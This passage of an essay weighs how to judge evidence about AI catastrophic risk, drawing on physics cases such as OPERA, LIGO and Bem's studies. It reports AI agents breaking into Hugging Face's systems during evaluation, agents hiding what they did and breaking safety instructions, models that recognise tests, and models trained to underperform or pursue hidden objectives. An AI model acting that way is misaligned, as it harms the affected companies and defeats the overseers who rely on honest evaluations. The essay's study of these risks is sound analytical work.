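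In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category. The asteroid is a good argument for taking such a risk seriously, since astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by measuring its path as quickly as they could.

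New events can change the odds, though usually not by much. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose such an incident had an 80% chance of happening by now if advanced AI will be very hard to control, and a 40% chance if ordinary engineering will be enough, since careless security could cause it in either case. The Bayes factor is then only 2. Both percentages are guesses, and someone who chose 80% and 8% would get a factor of 10.

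### Which safeguards carry over

Independent replication carries over well to AI risk if the second team uses a different test. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models, so a fault in one company's grader would not necessarily affect the other's results. But if a model detects that it is being tested in both sets of evaluations, the companies can agree and both be wrong. Repeating a company's evaluation with its own software is an even weaker check.

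The companies' safety frameworks work somewhat like preregistration, because each company writes down in advance which results will trigger which safeguards. Such a rule also lets people who disagree about the risk settle on a response before they know who is right. The rule loses much of its value if the company can change it after seeing the result. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders also can't check whether a rule is being followed if it is secret. According to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced AI.

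Planted test cases may be even more useful for AI than they were for LIGO, because researchers can build a model with a known fault. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The team that did not could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data.

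Later that year the UK's AI Security Institute tried a harder version. One team trained some models to deliberately do badly on tests and mixed them with ordinary models, and another team could not reliably tell them apart. Because ordinary models were included, the exercise also measured false alarms, which the planted Big Dog signal could not do. A fault that researchers train into a model may still be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally.

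Prompt reporting also applies to AI, but companies have reasons to avoid it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. OPERA waited about ten weeks to disclose its loose fibre-optic cable, while California's SB 53 gave AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

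A report should also separate what happened from what it might mean. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about the Hugging Face incident, gives the failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices as the default explanation. The panel's graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

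Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. He may be right, but the incident by itself supports the panel's more limited findings better than it supports his speech. There was a similar gap between the astronomers' paper on K2-18b and their press release.

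### How each side can use OPERA and Bem

A sceptic can point out that OPERA's physicists checked their clocks for months and still missed a loose fibre. AI evaluations are newer, and researchers often grade them with other AI models, so when a test suggests that a model is scheming against its developers, a fault in the test may be the more likely explanation. Bem's experiments are also a reason for caution about researchers who expect to find an effect. Safety researchers choose the scenario, the prompt, the grader and the examples they publish, and a long list of alarming demonstrations proves little if they all share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about forecasters, many of whom joined the field because they were already worried about AI.

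Someone worried about AI risk can reply that physicists doubted OPERA because a century of experiments supported relativity. No similarly well-supported theory predicts that people will keep control of machines more capable than themselves, so confidence that they will also needs evidence. A steady record of good behaviour in tests may not be enough, because a model that recognised the tests could produce one, just as a loose fibre gave OPERA consistent but wrong results. Selective reporting, a criticism of Bem's precognition studies, is also a concern with AI safety tests when companies run their own and have a financial interest in the results.

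The sceptic's argument is strongest against individual demonstrations, and researchers can answer it by repeating them with different graders and a fixed plan. The argument is a weaker reason to delay precautions. Physicists endangered nobody by waiting for a second measurement of the neutrinos, but a company that releases a model while it waits for repeat results may endanger people.

The worried reader's argument is strongest when a company claims that a very capable system is safe. As with the collider's safety report, an unnoticed fault in the tests may be far more likely than the disaster itself. But neither a possible fault in the tests nor the lack of a theory like relativity makes a catastrophe probable, so people who think one is likely still need evidence for that.
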